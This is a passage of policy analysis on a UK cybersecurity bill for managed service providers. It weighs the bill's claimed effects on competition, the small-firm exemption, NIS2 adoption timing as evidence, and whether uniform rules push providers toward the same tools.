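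The department expects the Bill to increase competition because careless companies could no longer undercut careful ones, but it offers no data for this either. It reports that 93% of organizations under the existing rules had not raised their prices because of them, which suggests that the costs were bearable. However, that figure would leave out companies that had closed or sold themselves to a larger rival.

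The exemption saves small providers the cost of compliance, so they can charge less than regulated rivals. But it also gives a provider with 49 staff a reason not to hire a fiftieth, and clients may prefer a regulated company because it seems safer. Researchers could look for these effects in the EU, where member states adopted NIS2 at different times. If the rules drive out smaller regulated companies, the number of providers with 50 to 100 staff should have fallen earliest in the countries that adopted NIS2 first.

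The other objection is that uniform rules make providers more alike. This depends on whether a rule prescribes a result or a product. The British government expects to draw on a framework that covers areas such as risk management and incident response. Providers could satisfy it with different tools, but in practice they may all buy the product that auditors know best. Insurers that require particular tools already push more directly toward uniformity.

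No study has measured whether providers chose more similar software after such rules took effect. Authorities could check this for banks and other financial firms by comparing the suppliers listed in their DORA registers from year to year, but small firms and their MSPs keep no such registers.
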